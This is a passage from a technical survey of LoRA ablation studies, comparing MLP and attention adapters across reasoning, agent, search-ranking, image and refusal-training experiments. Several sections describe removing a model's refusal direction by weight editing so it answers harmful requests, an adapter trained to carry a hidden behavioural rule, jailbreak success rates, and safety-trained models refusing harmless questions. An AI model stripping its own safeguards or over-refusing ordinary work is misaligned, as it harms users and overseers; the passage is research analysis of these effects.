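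| Benchmark | Base model | All adapters | Attention adapters removed | MLP adapters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 15 (50.0%) | 11 (36.7%) | 4 (13.3%) |
| MATH500 | 417 of 500 (83.4%) | 455 (91.0%) | 450 (90.0%) | 422 (84.4%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 97 of 198 (49.0%) | 115 (58.1%) | 102 (51.5%) | 100 (50.5%) |

The MLP adapters alone kept 50 percent of the gain on AIME'24, 87 percent on MATH500 and 28 percent on GPQA-Diamond. The attention adapters alone kept 13 percent on MATH500 and 17 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and the model did worse on AIME'24 than before any training.

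MATH500 gives the clearest result, a gap of 28 questions in favour of the MLP adapters. If each benchmark is treated as a random sample of questions, the standard error of that gap is about 10 questions, or less if the two versions of the model tend to fail on the same questions. The gap on GPQA-Diamond is two questions, which is no evidence either way. The drop below the base model on AIME'24 is three problems, also well within sampling error.

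The MLP adapters hold 75 percent of the parameters, so if the MATH500 gain were spread evenly across parameters, they would produce about 28 of the 38 extra correct answers. They produced 33, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The result supports the claim that the MLP part of this update accounts for more of the behaviour than the attention part, but it doesn't show that MLP adapters contribute more per parameter.

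The two parts also seem to depend on each other on the two harder benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, they gain 5 and 3 questions separately, while the full adapter gains 18. On AIME'24, one gains 4 and the other loses 3, while the full adapter gains 8. On MATH500, the separate gains of 33 and 5 add up to the full gain of 38. The shortfall on the harder benchmarks would be expected if the MLP adapters often need the attention adapters' output, as in the toy network with its threshold at 2. With so few questions, it could be partly noise.

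Hu, Ward and colleagues ran one half of this comparison on models whose training had changed all the weights. They replaced the MLPs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with those of its base model and kept the fine-tuned attention and embeddings. The hybrid averaged 29 percent accuracy across four benchmarks and wrote about 1,240 tokens per answer. When they added their sparse approximation of the MLP changes, accuracy rose to 55 percent and length to about 7,200 tokens. A hybrid made from the 64-layer QwQ-32B also showed little sign of reasoning.

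Some of that loss is general damage. The 7B hybrid fell into repetitive text in 32 percent of its answers, compared with 0.2 percent for the intact reasoning model, and retraining the normalisation parameters to fit the mixed weights hardly helped. The hybrids show that the attention changes are not enough without the MLP changes, but not that the MLP changes would be enough without the attention changes. Ward and colleagues' test suggests that they would be only partly enough.

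*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small adapter on the attention output projection alone can reproduce most of a reasoning gain, so reasoning does not have to be learned in the MLPs. Ward and colleagues also studied only one model, tested it mostly on mathematics, and trained it on a small dataset that they say probably did not teach everything larger ones do. Because a rank-one down adapter can write in only one direction, training may have relied on the gate and up adapters for changes that a full fine-tune would have made elsewhere.

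### Removing one component at a time

For the finer comparison, Ward and colleagues deleted each of the 448 adapters in turn, and separately all seven adapters in each layer. They scored each deletion by how much it changed the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the probability that the model gives to next token t with all adapters in place, and Q(t) is the probability after the deletion, the usual form is

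KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose that the intact model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.4, and that a deletion changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.6 × log 2 + 0.4 × log(4/7), or about 0.19. It would be exactly the same if the two words were "So" and "Thus", where the change would hardly matter to the solution.

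MLP adapters had a much larger effect on this score than attention adapters, and gate adapters had the largest average effect. Adapter size can't explain why gate adapters had a larger effect than up and down adapters, but the difference is consistent with the fact that only a gate adapter can open a closed neuron in its own layer. The result supports the claim about gate and up projections only for gate, since up adapters had a smaller average effect. It also doesn't show that a gate adapter is necessary in general, since *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports successful refusal training with adapters on the up projection alone.

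Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the greatest effect. The first three are about 70 percent of the way through the 64-layer network, just inside its central half (layers 17 to 48) but much deeper than the layers that Chowdhury and colleagues adapted (7 to 14 of 32). Layer 62 is almost at the output.

KL divergence may exaggerate the importance of late layers, because later layers can partly compensate for a deletion in an early one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the predicted word. They also compared what each layer adds directly to the prediction with how much the prediction changes when that layer's output is replaced. These two measures of importance agreed well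 only in the late layers, where little of the network remains to compensate.

More than 40 later layers can compensate for a deletion in layer 20, but at most two can compensate for one in layer 62. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs tend to reduce the probability of the most likely word. An adapter in layer 62 might therefore change how confident the model is at each token, which would raise the divergence without affecting the reasoning much.

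This can't be the whole explanation, because if the score simply rose towards the output, layers 47 to 61 would all have outranked layers 44 to 46, and they didn't. KL divergence also has some value as a stand-in for accuracy. When Hu, Ward and colleagues deleted whole classes of features from their sparse modules, deleting the reasoning and general-language classes gave almost equal divergences (0.053 and 0.054) and almost equal losses of accuracy (2.9 and 2.7 points). Deleting the technical class gave about half the divergence and a loss of 1.7 points. But each deletion covered every layer, so these results don't test whether scores for early and late layers are comparable. Ward and colleagues' own benchmark runs grouped the adapters by type, not depth, so their ranking of layers rests on KL divergence alone.

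## Keeping or removing parts of updates for agents, search ranking and image recognition

In the reasoning adapter, the MLP part of the update accounted for more of the gain than the attention part. The attention part accounts for more when a model learns to rank search results. In an image model, experimenters could remove one part of the update without losing accuracy, even though that part alone could produce most of the accuracy gain.

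### A household agent with a hidden rule

ALFWorld is a text game in which the player types commands to complete household chores, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,477 games by an expert player. To test whether an AI agent could work out and describe what an adapter had learned, they needed a behaviour that nobody could guess. For one adapter, they changed the expert games to include a pointless step, typing "inventory" immediately before the winning action. On 134 unseen games, the model with this adapter won 90 percent and followed the rule in 87 percent, while the base model won 26 percent and never followed it.

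They then ran keep tests on 60 development games. A game counts towards the rule score only if the model wins it and types "inventory" just before the winning action. The table shows their rates as numbers of games. The model's 28 layers are numbered from 0.

| Part of the update kept | Games won | Won with the rule followed | Share of wins that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54 (0.90) | 54 (0.90) | 100% |
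| MLP only | 55 (0.92) | 55 (0.92) | 100% |
| Attention only | 46 (0.77) | 4 (0.07) | 9% |
| Layers 0–8 | 29 (0.48) | 0 (0.00) | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 | 50 (0.83) | 31 (0.52) | 62% |
| Layers 19–27 | 30 (0.50) | 29 (0.48) | 97% |

The MLP part reproduces both behaviours in full. Attention alone is enough to win most games, but it almost never produces the rule. The attention adapters have only a quarter of the parameters, but size is a poor explanation for this failure, because the same adapters were large enough to teach most of the game. (In another of the experiments, the base model won only 8 of 60 development games.)

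The rule's timing seems to be the difficult part. When Swadha and colleagues stated the rule in the base model's prompt, the model typed "inventory" at some point in 84 percent of games, but just before the last step in only 7.5 percent. Following the rule requires detecting that the next action will win. This is consistent with the view that MLP neurons act as detectors, although the keep tests don't show which neurons respond.

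The middle-band model (layers 9 to 18, inside the central half of the network) won at least 20 more games than either of the other models, a clear difference given a standard error of about five games. On the rule, however, it led the late-band model by only two games, and the late-band model followed the rule in 29 of its 30 wins. The late-band model may have won mostly easy games, so the percentages in the last column aren't strictly comparable. Still, the middle layers seem to contribute more to playing well and the late layers more to following the rule. Swadha and colleagues didn't remove the bands one at a time, so their results don't show whether any band is necessary. They also didn't separate the gate, up and down projections.

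They also looked for the rule in the model's activations. They averaged the difference between the adapted and base models' residual streams over 200 game states, subtracted what their three ALFWorld adapters had in common, and converted the remainder into words. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for this adapter but 447th and 5,113th for the other two. This is weak evidence about where the rule originates, because they chose the layer after seeing the results, and a word the model is about to write should be visible near the output wherever the responsible weights are.

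A third adapter was trained on the expert games without any added rule. The complete adapter won 46 of the 60 games, but its MLP part alone won 58 and layers 9 to 18 alone won 56. Swadha and colleagues warn that differences of a few games are noise, but the 12-game gap between the complete adapter and its MLP part is more than three standard errors, so the attention part may have made the model play worse.

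### Attention has the larger share in search ranking

In many search systems, a fast retriever collects candidate documents and a slower reranker puts them in order. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval*, turned Llama 2 into a reranker called RankLLaMA. The model takes a query followed by a document as input, and a linear layer converts the last token's final vector into a relevance score. They trained it with LoRA on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with about 500,000 training examples, to score a relevant passage above irrelevant passages that the retriever had ranked highly.

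Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, trained rank-8 adapters for the same task on three 32-layer models, then deleted either the attention or the MLP updates. They scored the rankings with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are closer to the top.

| Updates present | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
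| MLP only | 0.434 | 0.439 | 0.626 |
| Attention only | 0.599 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Both | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.757 |

Attention alone beat the MLP alone in all three models, although attention adapters have fewer parameters at equal rank. This counts against the claim that the MLP part of an update carries more of the new behaviour. Attention probably did better because a reranker has to compare the words of a document with those of a query, and only attention moves information between tokens.

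Nijasure and colleagues then trained new adapters on the MLPs alone. In Llama these scored 0.750, which is 98 percent of the score with both attention and MLP adapters. When both kinds were trained together, keeping only the MLP part gave a score of just 0.434. The placement test therefore shows that the MLPs can learn nearly the whole task, which the keep test alone would not reveal.

Most of the MLP-only adapter's effect came from layers 5 to 15, again numbered from 0. Keeping only these layers gave 0.668 in Llama (85 percent of the gain), 0.556 in Mistral and 0.590 in Pythia. In Pythia, keeping the other 21 layers instead gave only 0.402. Three of the 11 layers come before the central half of the network and none is in its second half, so this is evidence for a region somewhat earlier than the middle. The effect of the remaining layers differed by model. Adding layers 0 to 4 raised Pythia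 from 0.590 to 0.746 but barely helped Mistral, while adding layers 16 to 31 raised Mistral from 0.556 to 0.683 but raised Pythia by only 0.03.

Nijasure and colleagues also deleted the down-projection updates from the MLP-only adapters. With only the gate and up updates, Llama scored 0.737, a loss of about 0.01. They conclude that the gate and up projections matter much more than the down projection. The test shows that Llama can do without the down update, but the gate and up adapters hold two thirds of the parameters, and they report no score for the down update alone, which might also recover much of the performance. Pythia has no gate projection, so its results can't help settle the question.

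### Which attention layers the reranker needs

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, examined depth more finely in RankLLaMA-7B, which has rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 layers. They removed only attention updates and kept every MLP update, so their results show which attention layers matter once the MLPs have changed, but not whether attention or the MLPs matter more.

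Each of their 50 queries came with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. With one relevant passage, NDCG is 1/log₂(1 + rank), so first place scores 1 and third place scores 0.5. Fine-tuning raised the average NDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. A random order would average about 0.21, so the base model ranked at chance. Changing one attention head rarely alters the order, so for single heads they measured how far the relevant passage's score exceeded the other passages' scores.

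| Attention updates cut by | Removal hurts most in | Keeping helps most in |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | Layers 7–19 and 26–29 | Layers 10–18 and 25–32 |
| Single layer | Layers 14 and 29 | Layers 14 and 29 |
| Window of six layers | Layers 13–18 | Layers 10–18 |

Both tests point to layers 10 to 18, in the middle of the network, with layer 29 as an isolated exception near the output. A separately trained version for longer documents gave a similar region, layers 7 to 16.

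Keeping the attention updates in a window from layers 10 to 18 gained more than 0.4, over half the full improvement of 0.712. Perlman and colleagues measured this gain from the base model, which has no MLP updates either, so the 0.4 includes whatever the MLP updates achieve on their own. That contribution may be large, since MLP updates produced 43 percent of the gain in the Llama reranker above. A large contribution would also explain why keeping the updates in almost any single attention layer gave about the same improvement. The comparison between windows is still fair, because every run had the same MLP updates. The random passages are an easier test than the misleading ones a real reranker has to rank, and ranking harder candidates might depend on different layers.

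To find out what the attention updates do, Perlman and colleagues measured where each head's attention went before and after fine-tuning. They left out attention to the first token, which receives a large share regardless of content. After fine-tuning, document tokens attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22, and attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19. Attention between identical words mostly fell from layer 11 onwards. Windows where attention to rare words grew more tended to be more useful to keep, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.71 for attention from document to query and 0.37 for attention between identical words. Neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so the 27 windows provide far fewer than 27 independent observations. The correlations suggest that the middle layers help the model connect a document with the distinctive words of a query,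 but no experiment changed these attention patterns directly to see whether ranking got worse.

### A sufficient part that can be removed

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained to place pictures and captions in a shared vector space. It classifies a picture by finding the class caption with the closest vector. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP's image network to recognise financial chart patterns, flowers, land use in satellite images, and aircraft models. The larger of the two versions they used has 24 layers, so these experiments don't test changes to its middle layers. CLIP's MLPs also have no gate projections.

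They call their removal test "reversion" and their keep test "retention". They applied both to the MLPs and to the value and output projections of attention. "Cost" in the table is the drop in accuracy from resetting that part to its original weights.

| Task | Accuracy before → after | Gain kept by value/output alone | Gain kept by MLP alone | Cost of reverting value/output | Cost of reverting MLP |
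|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 81% | 99% | 0.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 55% | 86% | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Satellite | 47.0% → 97.7% | 87% | 96% | 1.0 point | 2.4 points |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 43% | 68% | 6.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 44% | 81% | 3.0 points | 12.4 points |

On charts, keeping only the value and output updates raises accuracy from 13.6 to 82.2 percent, yet reverting them in the fully fine-tuned model does not lower accuracy. Liao and colleagues had predicted that these updates would recover at most a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning, but the updates recovered more than that in all five settings.

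The two tests give different results partly because accuracy measures only whether the correct caption scores highest, not by how much. Reverting the value and output updates on charts cut the correct caption's average lead from 7.6 to 6.1, but it usually stayed ahead. The shares that the value/output, query/key and MLP updates each recover on their own add up to between 130 and 218 percent for accuracy, but only 84 to 112 percent for the lead. The updates therefore add to the lead almost independently. They look redundant when measured by accuracy because one of them is often enough to put the correct caption first, much as in the toy network with its threshold at 1.

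*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes this distinction by classifying how components combine as AND, OR or ADDER gates. The toy network is an OR gate when its threshold is 1 and an AND gate when it is 2. Removal tests and keep tests each find every input to an ADDER. The CLIP updates behave roughly like an ADDER when scored by the lead and, on the easier tasks, like an OR when scored by accuracy. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result for components that add to a single score. Copying in the activation of any one of them can be enough to flip the model's decision, even though deleting any one doesn't change it. This can happen without any component compensating for another's removal, so a weak removal effect isn't by itself evidence of self-repair.

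The MLP did better than the value and output projections on every measure in the table, but it also has four times as many weights. Liao and colleagues controlled for size only on the attention side, by keeping random sets of individual weight changes. Each set had as many changes in each layer as the value and output matrices have weights, which is a sixth of the layer's attention and MLP weights. These sets recovered 26 to 61 percent of the improvement in the model's loss on the evaluation images, compared with 48 to 82 percent for the value and output updates. A random sixth of an update can therefore recover far more than a sixth of the gain, so a part that recovers more than its share of the parameters may still be no better than a random selection of the same size. None of the language-model experiments above included a random control of matching size.

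### Necessity, sufficiency and overlap across the tasks

The next table gives the results as percentages of the gain from fine-tuning. The ALFWorld and ranking updates have only two parts, so the loss from removing one part is the share of the gain that the other does not recover. The ALFWorld row for winning uses 8 wins in 60 as the base model's score. In the CLIP rows, "attention" means the value and output projections.

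| Behaviour | MLP alone | Attention alone | Lost without MLP | Lost without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, hidden rule | 102 | 7 | 93 | −2 |
| ALFWorld, winning | 102 | 83 | 17 | −2 |
| Ranking, Llama | 43 | 71 | 29 | 57 |
| Ranking, Mistral | 54 | 68 | 32 | 46 |
| Ranking, Pythia | 77 | 90 | 10 | 23 |
| CLIP, charts | 99 | 81 | 2 | 0 |
| CLIP, aircraft | 68 | 43 | 29 | 14 |

The hidden rule is the only case in which one part is both necessary and sufficient. Winning at ALFWorld depends much less on the MLP updates, even though they belong to the same adapter, so which part of an update matters depends on the effect the experimenter measures. In ranking, neither part is fully sufficient, and attention matters more on both tests.

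The two parts overlap somewhat in every row, since their separate gains add up to more than 100 percent. Ward and colleagues found the opposite on their two harder reasoning benchmarks, where the parts achieved much less separately than together. Within CLIP, too, the overlap is smallest on aircraft, the task with the lowest final accuracy. Parts may look interchangeable on easy tests because each can get most answers right alone. If so, repeating a removal test with harder questions or a continuous score could reveal a contribution that doesn't show up in accuracy on an easy benchmark.

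## Choosing projections and layers for refusal training

Of the studies that restrict training to chosen matrices or layers, the closest to the hypothesis is *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, first released in July 2025 and revised in 2026. In it, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman tried to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests without making them worse at reasoning. They got their best results from rank-one adapters on the up projections, and using these only in the middle third of the network worked almost as well as using them in every layer.

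### The safety tax

Reasoning training tends to weaken a chat model's refusals, and restoring them by training tends to damage its reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the second effect in *Safety Tax* and measured it on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that Muennighoff and colleagues made from Qwen's 32B chat model. They fine-tuned all its weights for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length first. The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 test questions that the model answered harmfully.

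| Model | AIME'24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse on all three benchmarks than it was before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered benchmark scores less but left many more harmful answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance that safety training causes, or zero if there is no drop.

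Part of the drop in reasoning scores after refusal training comes from models refusing harmless questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that fully fine-tuned models often refuse coding problems unless the evaluation forces the answer to begin as code. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that full fine-tuning on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54 to 9 percent. Forgetting alone would not explain a score that low, because guessing on the exam's four-option questions would get about 25 percent.

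Models need few examples to learn to refuse, but learning when not to refuse is harder. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten DirectRefusal examples made models refuse harmful requests about as well as 1,000 did, and that models trained on DirectRefusal's fixed template also refused too many harmless requests.

### Comparing checkpoints

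Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned three models on DirectRefusal. DeepSeek had already trained these models to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. Two were based on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one on Llama, with 8 billion. They measured safety as the share of 310 policy-violating requests that received a safe reply, as judged by a separate classifier. A second set of harmful requests gave the same pattern. They tested reasoning on AIME'24, GPQA and two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and averaged accuracy over eight sampled answers per question.

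Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, with a checkpoint evaluated after every epoch. Each checkpoint has a safety score and an accuracy score, and it lies on the Pareto frontier if no other checkpoint is better on one score and at least as good on the other. Suppose three checkpoints have (safety, accuracy) scores of (0.90, 0.60), (0.96, 0.55) and (0.94, 0.50). The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't, because the second beats it on both scores. One adapter placement has a better trade-off than another if its frontier lies closer to high scores on both.

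With rank-4 adapters on the MLPs, the best 7B checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original reasoning model on AIME and both coding benchmarks, and fell slightly short on GPQA. They scored about 0.03 lower on safety than full fine-tuning, a difference of roughly nine requests out of 310. In the 14B model, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on safety but had a small, persistent loss of accuracy.

Picking the best of ten checkpoints slightly inflates LoRA's score. Even with eight answers to each of AIME's 30 problems, sampling noise can have a standard error of up to 3 percentage points. If ten equally good checkpoints each had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would exceed their true accuracy by about 3 points on average, while the original model gets only one score. This bias mostly cancels when comparing two adapter placements with the same number of checkpoints. The comparison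 with full fine-tuning is also weaker because every run used the same learning rate. LoRA usually works best at a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate may make full fine-tuning look more destructive than it needs to be.

### Rank, projection and depth

Xue and Mirzasoleiman plot these comparisons but give no table of scores, so the order of the placements is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

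| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1, 4, 8 or 64 | Accuracy generally falls as rank rises, but barely between 1 and 8; safety drops notably from 4 to 64 |
| Type of block | MLP only, or MLP and attention | No clear difference |
| MLP projection | Gate, up or down alone, or all three | Up alone is best, even compared with all three; down alone is noticeably worse |
| Depth, in a 48-layer model | Layers 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40 | Layers 17–32 are best; the other two are noticeably worse |

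Rank one is enough here even though full fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions. To measure this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman computed the stable rank of the full update in the 14B model,

‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂²

which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole update and 10 if ten directions contribute equally. In most layers it was between 40 and 100. They suspect that the unneeded directions are what interfere with reasoning.

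The drop in safety at rank 64 is harder to explain, because full fine-tuning, with no limit on rank, did better. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are difficult to optimise. The scale factor α/r may also have contributed. They kept α at 16, so the factor fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64. Dividing by r should keep training speed roughly comparable across ranks, but they used one learning rate throughout and so did not test this.

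The gate, up and down adapters were equal in size, so size can't explain the differences between them. The down projection also came last when Qiu and colleagues trained adapters on one projection at a time in Llama2-7B, though there the up adapters were only slightly ahead of the gate adapters.

To test depth, Xue and Mirzasoleiman put rank-one adapters on the up projections of 16 layers in the 14B model, which gave about 300,000 trainable parameters. Adapting the middle 16 layers gave as good a trade-off on AIME and GPQA as adapting all 48, and only a slightly worse one on the coding benchmarks.

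The three windows overlap a good deal. Half of the late window's layers (25 to 32) and four of the early window's also belong to the middle window, so only layers 21 to 24 are unique to it. Either those four layers matter a lot, or the adapters work best when they also cover the layers on both sides. No window included the first four layers or the last eight, and three quarters of the late window lies within the central half of the network. The test is therefore evidence that the adapters work better in one part of the centre than in neighbouring parts, not that they work better in the centre than at the two ends.

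### A good trade-off is not a location

"Best" in these comparisons means the best combination of refusing harmful requests and solving problems. It does not measure how much of the refusal behaviour a projection holds after ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if gate adapters reached a safety score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.45, and up adapters reached 0.97 and 0.60, most developers would choose the up adapters, although the gate adapters produced more refusal. A projection could even rank lower because changes to it affect behaviour so strongly, if those changes also reduce accuracy on mathematics problems.

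So the result doesn't contradict the larger effect of gate adapters in Ward and colleagues' reasoning adapter, where all the projections trained together and the score measured disruption. It also doesn't show that unrestricted training would put refusal in the up projections. That inference is risky because the stable ranks show that full fine-tuning used dozens of directions per matrix to teach what one direction could. A keep test on the fully fine-tuned model, one projection at a time, would be much better evidence of where refusal is stored.

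### Possible reasons for the up projection's success

Xue and Mirzasoleiman say they don't know why the up projection does best. Having fewer parameters might explain why up alone beats all three MLP projections together, but not why it beats gate or down.

Up adapters may have fewer side effects than gate adapters. Suppose a neuron's up output is 1, and its gate output is 2 on harmful requests and −4 on mathematics problems. An adapter then adds 5 to either the gate or the up output on both kinds of prompt.

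| Adapter | Change in activation, harmful request | Change in activation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +8.8 | −0.4 |
| Gate | +5.2 | +0.8 |

With a shift of 5, the up adapter's unwanted effect is 4 percent of its intended effect, while the gate adapter's is 15 percent, because the gate adapter opens the neuron on problems where it had been closed. With a shift of 1, the unwanted effects are very small and about equal. This explanation therefore works only if the adapters make large changes, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

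Alternatively, the model may already detect harmful requests and only need a stronger response to them. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* argues that reasoning training masks a model's earlier safety mechanisms without removing them. The paper restores them with LoRA adapters on a few layers. If the neurons that detect harmful requests still have open gates, an up adapter can strengthen their output without opening more gates. This would also explain why ten examples are almost enough.

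The poor result for down adapters is the most puzzling. A rank-one down adapter can add only one fixed vector to a layer's output, but adding one fixed vector is known to make chat models refuse, so this limit does not obviously explain the result. The use of a single learning rate for all projections may be a better explanation. Most of the neuron activations that a down adapter takes as input are close to zero, so the same learning rate may have a weaker effect there after the same number of steps. Tuning the rate separately for each projection would test this with little extra compute. Until someone does, the ranking of the projections may partly reflect how well one learning rate suits each of them.

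### Refusal directions in middle layers

The fixed vector comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and each token position between the instruction and the answer, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted its average over 128 harmless ones. From the resulting candidate vectors, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while changing little else.

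Call this vector r, and r̂ the same vector scaled to length 1. Adding r to the residual stream at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. To remove the direction, they applied

x ← x − (r̂ · x) r̂

at every layer and token, and the models then answered most harmful requests.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect their depth result to this work and to related studies, in which the directions that control safety behaviour are most prominent in the middle layers. The connection is plausible, since adapters in those layers could write the direction close to where the rest of the network uses it. But the location of a direction is only indirect evidence about weights, since any earlier layer may have produced a direction found at layer 24. The removal experiment doesn't show which depth matters either, because it acted on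 all layers at once.

Arditi and colleagues also removed refusal by editing weights. They subtracted the refusal direction from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the down projections, and left the gate and up projections unchanged. This edit has exactly the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. So the matrices convenient for deleting refusal differ from those Xue and Mirzasoleiman found best for teaching it.

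Two studies using different methods and other models give a similar picture of depth, but they don't agree on where the middle is. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared the features behind refusals about dangerous content with those behind refusals that deflect by talking about the model itself. Their effects were most distinct at layer 20. At layer 31, removing the dangerous-content features also changed the wording, from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings about the request. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) places the important layers relatively deeper. In a 26-layer model, safe and unsafe examples separated most clearly in layers 15 to 23. Adapting layer 15 or 20 alone made the model safer than adapting layer 5 or 10 alone, and adapting all 26 layers gave worse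 results. In a 48-layer network, the same relative depth would be roughly layers 29 to 44, closer to the late window that did poorly in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's test.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later findings that families of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The success of rank-one adapters doesn't show that a single direction is enough, because one adapter in each of 48 layers can respond to 48 different directions.

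### Why low rank protects old abilities, and where it failed

In the 2026 version, Xue and Mirzasoleiman add a theory based on linear regression. One weight matrix has already learned an old task and now learns a new one, and the two tasks use orthogonal sets of input directions. The new task's inputs also contain weak noise in every direction it doesn't use. Full fine-tuning, run to convergence, removes all weights that respond to this noise, which includes everything the matrix knew about the old task. A LoRA update of rank r can't change that much. If the new task needs rank r_new and r is at least that large, the loss on the old task is at most about

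C (r − r_new) / d

where C is the loss of a matrix that has forgotten the old task completely and d is the old task's stable rank. With r_new = 1 and d = 100, a rank-1 update costs almost nothing, a rank-4 update at most 3 percent of C and a rank-64 update at most 63 percent. The reason is that training uses any spare rank to erase old weights. But if r is much smaller than the new task's stable rank, LoRA can't learn the new task well.

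The theory fits the decline in reasoning accuracy at higher ranks, but not the drop in safety at rank 64. It models a single linear matrix without gates or depth, so it can't explain the results for the up projection or the middle layers.

It suggests that LoRA should fail when the new task is complicated or the old one has few spare directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report one failure, on the small instruction-tuned model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Instruction tuning alone can't explain it, because Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on larger instruction-tuned models. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same refusal data. Jailbreak success is the percentage of attacks that obtain a harmful answer, so lower is better.

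| Model | MMLU before | MMLU, full | MMLU, LoRA | Jailbreaks before | Jailbreaks, full | Jailbreaks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 40.1 | <0.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 | 18.3 | <0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

LoRA preserved nearly all of the MMLU score in Qwen and Llama and most of it in Mistral, but a few more jailbreaks succeeded. Rank had a slight effect, but very low ranks tended to reduce general ability more, which is the reverse of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman found.

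Mou and colleagues attribute the result to geometry. The main input directions of their LoRA updates typically overlapped with those of the original weights by less than 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model has a region set aside for safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also measured less overlap for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, though the difference was sometimes small. When they forced the overlap lower, the trade-off improved on AIME, GPQA and MBPP+ but got slightly worse on HumanEval+.

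## Training adapters on MLPs, attention or selected depths

When Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught models to refuse, adapters on the MLPs alone did about as well as adapters on both the MLPs and attention. Refusal is easy to learn, though, and studies with broader training data find differences between placements. Their results differ on which placement is best, partly because few of them both match the number of trainable parameters and tune the learning rate for each placement.

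### Attention and MLP adapters of equal size

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, has the best-controlled comparison. They put adapters on the attention matrices, the MLPs or both in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Each layer of the Qwen model has many small MLPs and sends every token to eight of them. They tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration and measured log loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

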